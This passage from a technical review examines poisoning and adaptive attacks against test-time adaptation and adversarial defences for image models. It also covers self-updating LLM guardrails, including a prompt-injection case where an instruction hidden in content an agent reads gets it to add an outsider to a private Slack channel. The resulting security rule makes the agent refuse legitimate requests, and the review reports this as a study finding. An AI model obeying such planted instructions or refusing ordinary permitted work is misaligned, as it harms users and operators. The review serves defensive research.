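Cong and colleagues varied the order of benign and poisoned images fed to a DUA model before testing it on blurred CIFAR-10 images. They report the accuracies below. The poisoned shares are calculated from DUA's update rule and the paper's settings, assuming the weight keeps decaying through the whole stream.

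| Stream before the test | Poisoned share of the running mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 poisoned, then 500 benign | 6% | 66.60% |
| 500 poisoned, then 500 benign | 8% | 66.17% |
| 20 poisoned, then 100 benign | 27% | 64.47% |
| 500 benign, then 500 poisoned | 92% | 44.43% |

After adapting to the same thousand images, the model's accuracy was 66.17% when the benign images came last and 44.43% when the poisoned ones did. The frozen network scored 58.1%, so the order determined whether adapting improved or reduced accuracy. Sending ten times as many poisoned images made almost no difference once 500 benign ones had followed, which fits the nearly equal shares in the table.

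This recovery depends on enough suitable traffic. The benign images in the experiment all had the same blur as the test images, and a real service may take hours to receive 500 such images. Until then, everyone who uses it gets answers from the damaged model. Cong and colleagues expected a model to recover from all their attacks eventually, but they thought the temporary loss of accuracy could cause a safety incident.

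Fading cannot explain recovery in test-time training or TENT, because their gradient steps stay in the parameters. Cong and colleagues still saw broadly the same pattern in all four methods they tested, so the later benign updates must have pushed the parameters back. This can happen only while benign images still produce useful updates. A collapsed model strengthens its wrong answers whatever input it receives, and Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) say in *R.I.P* that resetting every parameter to its starting state is then the only remedy.

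## How serious is poisoning when the attacker has realistic limits?

The attackers described so far had advantages that an outsider who can only upload inputs lacks. Wu and colleagues let theirs read the model's current parameters and see every other image in the batch. Cong and colleagues usually let theirs send all the poisoned inputs before the test began. Two papers at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference each removed some of these advantages, though different ones, and reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much an operator should worry.

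### Four limits on the attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier experiments may have exaggerated the danger. They would hold the attacker to four limits:

- The attacker cannot read the live parameters. The operator updates the model on its own servers, so an outsider has at most the architecture and the starting state, for example because the operator began with a public network.
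- The attacker cannot see other users' inputs.
- Every query counts. Repeated queries from one user could set off an alarm, so each image the attacker submits, altered or not, uses up some of the attack budget.
- The poison has to arrive mixed in with other people's inputs while the model is in use.

The last limit is slightly unfair as a criticism of Cong and colleagues. They also tested streams in which each input had a fixed chance of being poisoned, and report significant damage from low shares of poison. But Su and colleagues class the attack as offline, partly because the poison was prepared in advance on a substitute network that never changed.

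### Keeping a copy of the live model

In Su and colleagues' attack, the attacker cannot see the live parameters, which change with every batch, and so works on a copy of the model that begins in the same starting state. Whenever the service returns class probabilities for the attacker's images, the attacker trains the copy to give the same probabilities, then uses it to prepare the next images. The service sees each finished image only once, so the attacker can make as many trial changes as needed without using up queries.

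The table shows how much the copy helped the attacker on CIFAR-10-C. It gives the error rate on other users' images when the same attack was prepared on each of three models.

| Attacker prepares the poison on | TENT | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 38.1% | 23.3% | 21.9% |
| Copy, updated from the service's answers | 54.1% | 45.2% | 26.8% |
| Live model | 56.8% | 52.3% | 27.4% |

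(EATA is ETA, the filtering version of TENT, with an added penalty against forgetting.) The copy gave the attacker 75% to 90% of the benefit of seeing the live parameters. Hiding them therefore protects the operator very little, which weakens one of the paper's reasons for doubting the earlier results. However, the experiments assume that the service returns a probability for every class. A service that returned only the predicted label would give the attacker less to copy.

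Not seeing other users' inputs is harder to work around. The attacker has to use its own images as stand-ins, and poisoned images that only fooled the copy had features far from those of ordinary images, so learning from them did little to the answers other users got. Su and colleagues added a constraint that keeps each poisoned image's features close to those of the original. Without it, the error in the copy row above would have been 20.2% for both TENT and EATA, barely above their error with no attack.

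The constraint helps the attacker only if their images resemble everyone else's. In these experiments, both came from the same corrupted test sets. An attacker who did not know that other users' images were currently foggy would probably do less damage.

### Damage on CIFAR-10-C

Su and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods on the 15 corruptions at the highest severity, using two kinds of poison they designed. One makes the model uncertain by spreading its probability over all the wrong classes. The other makes the model confident in one wrong class, and varies that class so that the poisoned inputs don't all push the model towards the same one. Half of the inputs were poisoned, and the table gives the error rate on the benign half. The frozen network's error was 43.81%.

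| Method | No attack | Uncertain poison | Confident poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 73.86% | 54.07% |
| RPL | 21.00% | 72.40% | 51.99% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 29.73% | 45.20% |
| TTAC | 17.41% | 18.67% | 34.00% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 24.56% | 26.80% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.54% | 18.12% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 17.00% | 19.06% |

TENT eventually classified about a quarter of benign images correctly, whereas the frozen network would have classified more than half correctly. RPL did almost as badly, although it had held up better than TENT in Cong and colleagues' experiments. EATA's filter removed much of the uncertain poison, but confident poison passed through and pushed the error just above the frozen network's.

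The attacks hardly changed the error rates of CoTTA and ROID. ROID gives more weight to images with confident and varied predictions, and keeps mixing the starting parameters back into the adapted ones. The highest error rates, 18.34% for CoTTA and 19.12% for ROID, came from an older attack designed for poisoning training data. Both are less than half the frozen network's error, so an operator using either method would have done far better to keep adapting, even with an attacker sending half the traffic.

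Under the new limits, the earlier test-time attacks did much less damage. Averaged over the seven methods, error rose from 18.3% to 20.1% with an adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack, to 21.7% with Cong and colleagues' attack, and to about 36% with each of the new attacks. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than people had believed. But the comparison puts Wu and colleagues' attack at a disadvantage. It was built to work when poisoned and benign inputs share a batch, and Su and colleagues describe placing poisoned batches between benign ones, so the two are never in the same batch.

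On CIFAR-100-C, the frozen network has an error of 46.2%. TENT does worse than that even without an attacker, at 60.3%, and poisoning raised its error to 92.1%. Poisoning raised SAR's error from 31.6% to 56.1%, so it also became worse than not adapting. CoTTA's error rose by less than a percentage point and ROID's by about three.

### How much poison, and how visible?

To supply half the traffic of a service that receives a million ordinary images a day, an attacker must send another million. A 10% share would still take about 111,000 images a day, and at that share the attacks did less damage. TENT's error was 39.2%, which is high but still below the frozen network's. EATA's was 22.2% and SAR's 19.9%, about four points and one point above their errors with no attack. Su and colleagues describe their attacks as effective whatever the budget, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of one point.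 An attacker could more plausibly reach a 50% share on a small service, or on a large one when traffic is low.

The poison was also easy to see in principle, because the attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 steps out of 255. Su and colleagues point out that heavy corruption makes the changes less noticeable. People may also never look at the pictures an attacker uploads, in which case the attacker only has to get past any automatic checks the operator runs.

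Su and colleagues compared poison spread evenly through the stream with the same amount concentrated in a short period. They report that concentrated poison generally does more damage, perhaps because consecutive updates in a bad direction reinforce each other. On CIFAR-10-C the difference was small. The average error over the seven methods rose from 36.3% to 36.8% with uncertain poison and from 35.6% to 36.4% with confident poison. RPL did better when the confident poison was concentrated. The largest errors for the two most robust methods rose to 20.86% for CoTTA and 20.12% for ROID.

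Concentration mattered more on ImageNet-C, where CoTTA and ROID were also less resistant than on CIFAR, where they were nearly immune. Each cell gives the error without an attack, then the highest error under any attack tested.

| Method | Spread-out poison | Concentrated poison |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 63.5% → 78.0% | 61.8% → 77.5% |
| SAR | 61.3% → 72.6% | 59.5% → 73.7% |
| CoTTA | 63.0% → 68.8% | 62.5% → 72.4% |
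| ROID | 53.4% → 59.9% | 50.4% → 59.8% |

CoTTA and ROID each lost between nine and ten points to concentrated poison. An ordinary evasion attack hurt them more than any of the new attacks did. Every method still beat the frozen network, partly because the frozen network's error was 82%. With a baseline that poor, a poisoned model can get much worse and still be better than not adapting.

### An attack that needs no labels

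Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, object to a different assumption, that the attacker knows the correct labels of the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues' attack uses those labels, but nobody has them at test time, not even an insider. When Rifat and colleagues ran the attack with the model's own predictions instead, it almost stopped working. TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C was 20.7% with predicted labels, compared with 33.6% with correct labels and 19.7% with no attack.

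Their replacement relies on the geometry of a trained network. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather tightly around a class mean, the means spread out evenly, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. The attacker can therefore group the images by predicted class and use distances in place of labels. It searches for changes to its own images that make the model's adaptation to the batch push the other images' features away from their class means, pull them towards the overall mean, and scatter them far from where they were before the update. Most of the increase in error comes from the scattering term, which alone raised TENT's error to 33.1%. All three terms together raised it to 38.0%.

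In the main experiments, the attacker altered 40 images in each batch of 200 by at most 8/255, and Rifat and colleagues measured the error on the other 160.

| Method, CIFAR-10-C | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, with labels | Label-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-measured statistics only | 20.0% | 34.1% | 38.9% |
| TENT | 19.7% | 33.6% | 38.0% |
| EATA | 23.1% | 36.8% | 40.2% |
| SAR | 19.7% | 33.5% | 37.3% |
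| SoTTA | 20.3% | 34.4% | 38.4% |

SoTTA filters its inputs and, like SAR, steers towards stable parameters. TENT's 19.7% matches the figure in Su and colleagues' table by coincidence, since the networks and severities differ. On ImageNet-C, the attacks with and without labels each raised TENT's error from 42.3% to about 50.6%.

By default, the attacker has the live parameters and knows the adaptation method. When Rifat and colleagues ran the attack with only the starting parameters, it was about two points less effective on CIFAR-10-C. Both papers found that an attacker can do nearly as much harm without the live parameters. But the label-free attack still calculates its changes from other users' images, which Su and colleagues' limits forbid.

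Rifat and colleagues call existing defences almost ineffective against this attack. Filtering out uncertain images fails because most of the altered images get confident predictions. SAR's avoidance of large, noisy gradients fails because the altered images produce gradients of ordinary size. Replacing the mean with the median in the normalisation layers, which should limit the effect of outliers, fails because images prepared using ordinary layers still work against it. Mixing the training statistics back in helped somewhat, cutting TENT's error from 38.0% to 33.6% at the strongest setting they tried.

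Their appendix contains a defence that did work, which was to start from a network trained on adversarial examples. TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C was then 18.0% under attack, compared with 16.2% without an attack. The drawback is that users would get less accurate predictions even if nobody ever attacked. On CIFAR-100-C with no attacker, TENT's error was 41.6% when it started from the adversarially trained network and 30.9% when it started from a standard one.

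### Where the two papers disagree

The papers disagree most clearly about SAR, which Su and colleagues found fairly sturdy and Rifat and colleagues found as fragile as the other methods. The table shows how many percentage points the strongest attack in each paper added to the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images. The papers used different networks, severities and sizes of change, so comparisons down a column are more informative than comparisons across a row.

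| Method | Su and colleagues, 10% poison | 20% poison | Rifat and colleagues, 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-measured statistics only | not run | not run | 11.2 | 18.9 |
| TENT | 18.5 | 41.8 | 10.3 | 18.2 |
| EATA | 4.2 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 17.1 |
| SAR | 1.0 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 17.6 |

In Rifat and colleagues' columns, all the methods suffer about equally, including SAR, EATA and the method that carries nothing from one batch to the next. Most of the damage there must therefore come through the normalisation statistics that the batch shares. In Su and colleagues' columns, the damage can only come through the updated parameters, and the filters that SAR and EATA apply to their updates make a large difference.

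The two groups therefore mostly measure different risks, and each considers the other's less realistic. Su and colleagues doubt that an attacker could see the rest of the batch. Rifat and colleagues argue that attacks needing consecutive poisoned batches stop working if the attacker can act only occasionally, or if the operator resets the model often. The argument about occasional attacks is weak, because Su and colleagues' spread-out poison did almost as much damage as their concentrated poison.

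The studies also tested different methods. Rifat and colleagues did not test CoTTA or ROID, the two methods that held up best in Su and colleagues' tests, so "almost ineffective" does not apply to those two.

Nguyen and Nguyen come closer to settling whether the shared-batch risk persists under realistic limits. Their attacker knows the starting parameters but not the adaptation method, and cannot see anyone else's inputs. The attacker has the narrower aim of making the model assign a chosen label to any image carrying a chosen pattern, such as a small patch, while its other answers stay roughly normal. On CIFAR-10-C, this worked on 79% to 96% of the marked images, depending on the pattern and on which of five adaptation methods the operator used. SAR was the most vulnerable method. However, the attacker's images must be in the same batch as the marked ones.

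CoTTA cut the success rate to about 13%. Nguyen and Nguyen then blurred, cropped and flipped the attacker's images, without otherwise tailoring the attack to CoTTA, and the rate rose back to about 41%. CoTTA may therefore have done well against Su and colleagues' poison partly because the attacks weren't designed to defeat it.

### Has anyone poisoned a defence that updates in use?

The methods above were all built for natural shift. A defence such as TAPT or TAME is a more tempting target, since operators install it because they expect attacks. Yet there seem to be no published experiments that poison the state carried between inputs by TAPT, TAME or any other test-time defence for vision-language models. The closest evidence is the collapses in the reset tables, though nobody designed those inputs to cause a collapse.

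There is more evidence for language models, but the safeguards there store rules or retrain on caught attacks instead of adjusting normalisation layers, so the results carry over only loosely. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for chat models, including some that accept images. A detector looks for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safety training. When it finds one, the system pairs the request with a refusal and fine-tunes the model's last layers on the pair. Fewer than ten examples of one image-based jailbreak were enough to stop later attempts.

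The main experiments of Yu and colleagues vary the share of jailbreaks and mix two kinds, but they include no attacker who tries to train the model to behave wrongly. One comparison suggests a weakness such an attacker could exploit. When the detector shared parameters with the fine-tuned layers, it misclassified more ordinary requests as jailbreaks, and the system then trained the model to refuse them. On one benchmark, that version refused 10.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 2.3% for the full system.

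Self-updating safeguards are already in commercial use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail, a separate model that screens a chat model's inputs and outputs, which the security company Sangfor has been retraining from live traffic since April 2026. Once at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster, the company's security staff decide whether they represent a new threat before any training begins, so a poisoner would have to get past them. *CAITLYN* (2026), which covers a self-updating defence for AI agents, warns that someone posing as an ordinary participant could submit fabricated attacks to a shared library and cause false alarms everywhere. The paper responds to this risk with an argument from the system's design but doesn't test it experimentally.

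Two papers from 2026 tested this. One of them, *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues), tested a guardrail that keeps a growing memory of attacks, each stored beside a similar harmless request. With 20% of the memory's input poisoned, the share of attacks that got through rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but the share of harmless requests the guardrail refused rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

Noor and Jiang (2026) did far more damage with a single poisoned episode in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. They attacked SED, which protects agents that use tools. After each task, a judge model checks whether the agent did something harmful, and if so, another model writes a rule to prevent a repeat. They hid an instruction in content that an agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. The agent followed it and the judge correctly flagged the action,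 but the new rule was so broad that the agent refused legitimate requests to add or invite people.

The agent completed 50 of 50 such requests before the poisoned episode and 18 of 50 (36%) afterwards. A second batch of runs gave 52% afterwards, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the agent refused at least one legitimate request in all ten of the main runs. Unrelated tasks were unaffected. The original attack still failed in all 60 attempts, and five other attempts to corrupt the defence so that it would let attacks through also failed. The poisoned rule stayed in memory through later harmless use, although its effect weakened.

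The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction, because otherwise there is no harmful episode to learn from. Three newer models that Noor and Jiang tried did not follow it. Even without an attacker, SED's judge sometimes flagged legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, and the rules derived from those mistakes also made the agent less useful.

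## Does resetting after every input make the model secure?

Poisoned inputs affected other users' answers through a shared batch or through a state carried from one input to the next. Processing each input alone and then resetting the model prevents both, so an attacker can no longer change anyone else's answers. The attacker may still fool the model with a directly altered picture.

### The independence guarantee

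Let r(t) stand for the random choices the system makes while it handles input t, such as where TAPT crops the picture. With a reset after every input, the update loop becomes

s(t) = U(s(0), x(t), r(t))

prediction(t) = f(x(t); s(t))

The earlier inputs x(1) to x(t−1) do not appear on the right-hand side, so the answer to input t depends only on that input, the starting state and the fresh random choices. If a hostile user replaced every other input in the stream, the probability of each possible answer to input t would stay the same. This holds for any update rule, any attack and any number of hostile users.

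Resetting after every input stops users from affecting one another only if the reset is complete. The state s has to include everything the system writes while handling one input and reads while handling a later one. Besides the adapted parameters, this can include the optimiser's momentum, running statistics, stored features, and counters such as the one behind DUA's shrinking weight. TDA, an online method for CLIP, keeps features of past images in queues and never changes the network, so restoring only the network's parameters would undo nothing. The starting state must also stay fixed. If the operator retrains it on logged traffic every month, users can affect one another again, though more slowly.

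Requests that share a random number generator also share its state. Each request advances the generator, so one user's traffic affects which random crops the next user's image gets. An attacker can hardly exploit this without predicting the generator's output, and giving each request its own secret seed removes the dependence.

The guarantee also fails if strangers' inputs share a batch, since Wu and colleagues could use their own inputs to change other users' answers in the same batch. DENT, a defence that applies entropy minimisation to adversarial examples, returns to its original parameters before every batch. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, nevertheless report breaking it completely when the attacker could collect many test images and choose the order in which to send them. Because DENT keeps nothing between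 batches, the order can have mattered only by determining which images shared a batch.

An operator can test for leaks by fixing the random seed, sending a test picture, flooding the system with strange inputs and sending the same picture again. If the two answers differ by more than rounding error, there is a leak, but identical answers don't prove there isn't one.

### What the attacker can still do

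Resetting does not protect the model against an evasion attack, such as the altered photograph of the death cap, because the altered photograph is the current input.

A reset also makes the attack easier to plan. Su and colleagues assume that the operator hides the live parameters, but this no longer helps, because every request begins from the starting parameters, which the attacker may know. An attacker who does can run the defence on their own computer, try thousands of alterations and upload only one that works. The same image will probably work again later, and for anyone else who uploads it.

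For such an attacker, the resetting model is a fixed classifier that computes its answers in a complicated and partly random way. Measuring how hard it is to fool requires an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, including its test-time update.

### How an adaptive attack works

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and a test-time update can interfere with this, as a much simpler defence illustrates. Suppose a system rounds every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Values of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 all become 0.5. Tiny changes don't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary attack makes no progress.

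An attacker who knows about the rounding computes the gradient at the rounded picture and applies it to the original, as if the rounding step were not there. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel value can rise from 0.52 to just over 0.55, which rounds to 0.6. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation, and it also works on update steps that have no useful gradient. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. An attacker can also craft altered pictures against the underlying fixed network and send those to the defended model, or search for them using only the labels the defended model returns.

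An attack may fail only because it is weak. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that accuracy under an imperfect attack is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or other iterative procedure for each input. Seven alter the image before a fixed network classifies it, and two change the signals inside the network. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). Running time is relative to the fixed network's.

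| Defence | Running time | Published | Re-tested | Fixed network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversaries | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
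| Reversal by natural supervision | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| ADP | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Every published figure was too high. Five of the defences used a fixed network that had already been hardened by training on adversarial examples. The test-time procedure added nothing to one of these networks and made the other four slightly worse. The other four defences improved on networks with little or no robustness. Croce and colleagues call those improvements minor, which is fair for three of them but not for ADP, which gained 33.7 points. Still, ADP takes 176 times as long to run as the fixed network, and the hardened network that HD builds on reaches 63.0% without any test-time procedure.

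Some of the inflated figures came from mistakenly testing on sets made up mostly of unaltered pictures. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to fool the network, as it often does with a hardened one, or when the network already gets the picture wrong. SODEF scored 60.9% on such a set, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues kept the alterations that had raised the loss most, including those that had not fooled the fixed network.

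The result for Anti-adversaries shows that a defence can make robustness hard to measure without making the network harder to fool. The defence alters each picture to raise the network's confidence in the class it already predicts. By design, this leaves the predicted class the same, apart from rare numerical errors, but it flattens the loss so much that gradient attacks stall. An attack that used only the predicted labels brought accuracy down to 66.6% both with and without the defence.

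Closed-loop control is a defence whose developers had argued that an adaptive attack on it was infeasible. Croce and colleagues tested their own copy, which had 34.5% accuracy against a 20-step attack that did not take the defence into account. Accuracy fell to 9.5% when the same attack used an approximate gradient of the defence, and to 5.6% under a stronger attack.

A defence that takes 40 or 400 times as long per picture also lets an attacker overload the service with 1/40 or 1/400 as many requests. But an adaptive attacker has to run the defence over and over, so Croce and colleagues think the extra computation could become a strength if it burdens the attacker even more than the defender.

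Unlike the nine defences, DENT fine-tunes the network's own parameters on the test input. It appeared to add more than 20 points to the robust accuracy of hardened networks when its developers ran AutoAttack directly on the adapting model. Chen and colleagues instead attacked the fixed network, searching for altered images that it misclassified with high confidence, and then gave those images to DENT. On the strongest of seven networks, DENT's robust accuracy fell from 78.8% to 59.5%, compared with 58.0% for the fixed network. Across all seven, taking the worst result from any attack, DENT's advantage over the fixed network ranged from −0.6 to +2.4 points.

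### Prompt-based defences

Nobody seems to have published an equally thorough test of the prompt-based defences for CLIP. When Sheng and colleagues tested R-TPT, they computed the adversarial examples on CLIP before any adaptation. They argue that this is more realistic because attackers rely on open models and do not know which defence the victim uses. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) presents a defence that adds a counter-perturbation to each picture, and it also assumes that the attacker has CLIP's weights but no access to the test-time operations.

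The convention continued into 2026. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) attacks plain CLIP and tests R-TPT and two other defences on the resulting images. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares a new defence with R-TPT and six others, and also defines the attack on CLIP's own scores. Even this easier kind of test can expose weaknesses. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu et al., 2026) reports that existing defences degrade sharply as attacks strengthen, because most of them apply a correction of fixed strength.

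It is reasonable to assume that someone who downloads a ready-made attack doesn't know about the defence, but R-TPT's code is public, so an operator can't count on the defence staying secret. The closest result to a test against an attacker who knows the defence is the attack on TAPT's alignment loss, which lowered TAPT's average by less than two points.

An ablation in the R-TPT paper suggests where an informed attacker would aim. On eight datasets, with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and a budget of 1/255, Sheng and colleagues switched parts of the defence on and off:

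| Parts in use | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 2.4% |
| Prompt update only | 3.6% |
| Plain average over the views | 41.3% |
| Weighted average over the views | 44.3% |
| Weighted average and prompt update | 45.8% |

Nearly all of R-TPT's robustness comes from averaging predictions over altered copies of the picture, and the test-time update adds 1.5 points. An informed attacker would therefore average gradients over many random crops and recolourings, a method designed to find changes that survive them.

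### The Illusion of Progress benchmark

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, compares eight methods that reset after each image with seven online methods that do not. The group attacked undefended CLIP with 100 gradient steps at a budget of 4/255 and gave the resulting images to the resetting methods. The table shows average robust accuracy over ten datasets on ViT-B/16.

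| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 1.8% |
| C-TPT | 1.8% |
| RLCF | 1.8% |
| TPT | 1.9% |
| TPS | 2.0% |
| TTL | 9.8% |
| MTA | 26.1% |
| R-TPT | 37.6% |
| ZERO | 37.7% |

Four of the eight resetting methods did no better than plain CLIP against an attacker who knew nothing about them. Their average accuracy was 2%, but it falls below 0.1% without one dataset of aircraft pictures. The attack evidently worked badly on that dataset, where plain CLIP kept 18% accuracy, compared with at most 0.2% on any other.

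The three best methods all combine predictions from many views of the image. ZERO takes a vote among the most confident views, without any gradient step, and it matched R-TPT, which agrees with the ablation above. Resetting did not make any of these methods robust, and the adaptation itself seems to matter little for the best two.

For the online methods, the benchmark measured how mixing adversarial pictures into the stream affected accuracy on the unaltered ones, by comparing accuracy with and without the adversarial pictures. Plain CLIP scored 55.92% in both cases, so the scores must cover only the unaltered pictures. The test used ResNet-50 and had eight entries, counting two versions of one method, DMN, separately.

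| Online method | Without adversarial pictures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| DMN, light augmentation | 57.5% | 55.6% |
| OnZeta | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| TDA | 58.1% | 56.5% |
| ECALP | 59.0% | 57.5% |
| BoostAdapter | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| DPE | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| DMN | 57.9% | 57.8% |
| DynaPrompt | 56.8% | 56.9% |

Five of the eight methods lost more than a point of accuracy. Sheng and colleagues suspect that some methods store adversarial images in memory, which distorts their representation of each class. A method that resets after every image would have lost nothing, by the independence guarantee.

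The losses were concentrated on satellite pictures. There the lightly augmented DMN's accuracy fell from 35.8% to 14.8%, well below plain CLIP's 23.1%, while it rose slightly on average across the other nine datasets. TDA's drop on satellite pictures, from 33.3% to 23.1%, accounts for almost two thirds of its average loss. Six of the eight methods still beat plain CLIP with adversarial pictures in the stream. The experimenters made those pictures to be misclassified by CLIP, not to disrupt the adaptation, so the damage was incidental and a deliberate poisoner might do more.

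### Who moves last?

Test-time adaptation seems to give the defender the advantage of moving second. A frozen model is set before the attacker acts, but an adapting model changes after it receives the attacker's picture. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) describes the hope that this order will help the defender.

Suppose an operator has two versions of a model. Version A misreads pictures with one kind of alteration and version B misreads pictures with another. If the operator has to choose a version first, the attacker picks the matching alteration and always wins. If the attacker has to choose first, the operator looks at the picture, picks the other version and always wins. In general, for a loss L that depends on the state s and the altered picture x′,

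max over x′ of (min over s of L) ≤ min over s of (max over x′ of L)

The left side is the loss when the defender moves last. It is never larger than the right side, which is the loss when the attacker moves last.

Real adaptation falls short of the left side because the operator has no label and can't choose the state with the lowest loss. The update rule picks a state by some substitute such as entropy. The rule is also fixed in advance, so an attacker who knows it can work out the reply before moving:

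maximise L(f(x′; U(s(0), x′)), y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

If U involves no randomness, the attacker in effect moves last again. The attacker can't know only the random choices that the defender makes after the picture arrives, which Chen and colleagues call private randomness.

The problem is still awkward to solve because x′ is both the picture to classify and the data for the update. An attacker can let the model adapt to the current altered pictures, attack the adapted model, and repeat. Chen and colleagues found this weak, since each new set of pictures changes the model it was made to fool. Their stronger method keeps every adapted model from earlier rounds and searches for pictures that fool all of them, because such pictures are expected to fool the next model too.

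The difference was largest for a defence that trains a new network from scratch on the labelled training data and the unlabelled attacked images. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 66.6% against AutoAttack images made for a fixed network, 54.0% against the repeat-and-adapt attack, and 5.5% against the attack on all the earlier models. The repeat-and-adapt figure was therefore about ten times too high.

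### Is a carried state harder to hit?

There is a security argument against resetting. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) argues that any fixed model, even one that makes random choices, is a "sitting duck" for an attacker who finds one mistake and exploits it repeatedly. He therefore calls for models that change their decisions continually during deployment. A model that resets after every input is fixed in this sense, so a death-cap picture that works once will keep working. If the state carries over, the model may have changed by the time the attacker returns.

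The change has to be large enough to matter, though. Altered pictures that fool one network often fool similar ones, and most adaptation methods change only a small part of the network. The attacker may also track the model as it changes. In Su and colleagues' poisoning experiments, a copy trained on the service's answers gave the attacker most of the benefit of seeing the live parameters.

Chen and colleagues tested RMC, a defence whose network changes with each input. Before each prediction, RMC fine-tunes the network left by the previous picture, using the stored adversarial training examples that most resemble the new one. In their tests, the attacker could not see RMC's live state or random choices and had to simulate both. The tests included MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and each run covered 1,000 pictures.

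| Dataset and starting network | Fixed network | RMC, attack that ignores it | RMC, strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.0% | 97.7% | 0.5% |
| MNIST, hardened | 87.7% | 95.7% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |

When the starting network was already hardened, the model whose state kept changing was easier to attack than the fixed one. The test was somewhat biased against the argument that a changing model is harder to attack, because every picture in the stream came from the attacker. In a shared service, other people's pictures would also change the state, in ways the attacker could not see.

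Unpredictability did help in another experiment by Chen and colleagues. Whenever a set of test pictures arrived, they trained a new network from scratch on adversarial examples, with fresh random choices that the attacker could not know. The attacker prepared pictures against ten networks trained in the same way. Compared with a single fixed network trained by the same method, this defence raised robust accuracy from 45.3% to 54.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 94.3% on MNIST. It needs no memory of earlier inputs, so an operator could combine it with resets. But it requires a full round of adversarial training for every set of pictures, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack would remove the gain.

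## How often should an adapted model be reset?

An operator can choose any reset interval between one input and the whole stream. With a short interval, the model spends much of its time re-adapting. With a long interval, the model re-adapts less often, but errors have more time to build up and one poisoned input can affect more people.

### RDumb and the fixed schedule

The simplest policy, resetting on a fixed schedule, has been hard to beat on long streams. Press and colleagues tested it on 7.5-million-image streams from the CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions) benchmark. Each image has two corruptions, and one fades as the other grows. To keep the difficulty constant, they measured how accurately an unadapted ResNet-50 classified images with each combination of corruptions, then moved only between combinations with similar accuracy. The unadapted model's accuracy is about 34% on the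 easy streams, 17% on the medium ones and 2% on the hard ones.

RDumb adapts with ETA and restores the starting parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64 images, or about 117 times per stream. Its accuracy averaged 49.3% on the easy streams, 38.9% on the medium ones and 9.6% on the hard ones. EATA was the only earlier parameter-updating method that stayed above the frozen network at all three levels, and it averaged 48.2%, 35.4% and 8.7%. On the medium streams, ETA without resets scored 1.1%, so resetting added almost 38 points.

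RDumb did better than EATA on seven of nine networks with the medium streams and on five with the hard ones. The largest gap on the medium streams was on a vision transformer, where EATA scored 38.5%, the frozen network 42.0% and RDumb 50.2%.

Resetting works here because ETA adapts quickly. On each of four kinds of noise set aside for tuning, it reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Press and colleagues tried six intervals on streams of these noises, each 750,000 images long:

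| Interval in batches | Interval in images | Measured accuracy | Estimate from two costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 8,000 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 250 | 16,000 | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| 500 | 32,000 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 1,000 | 64,000 | 46.7% | 46.5% |
| 1,500 | 96,000 | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| 2,000 | 128,000 | 46.4% | 46.5% |

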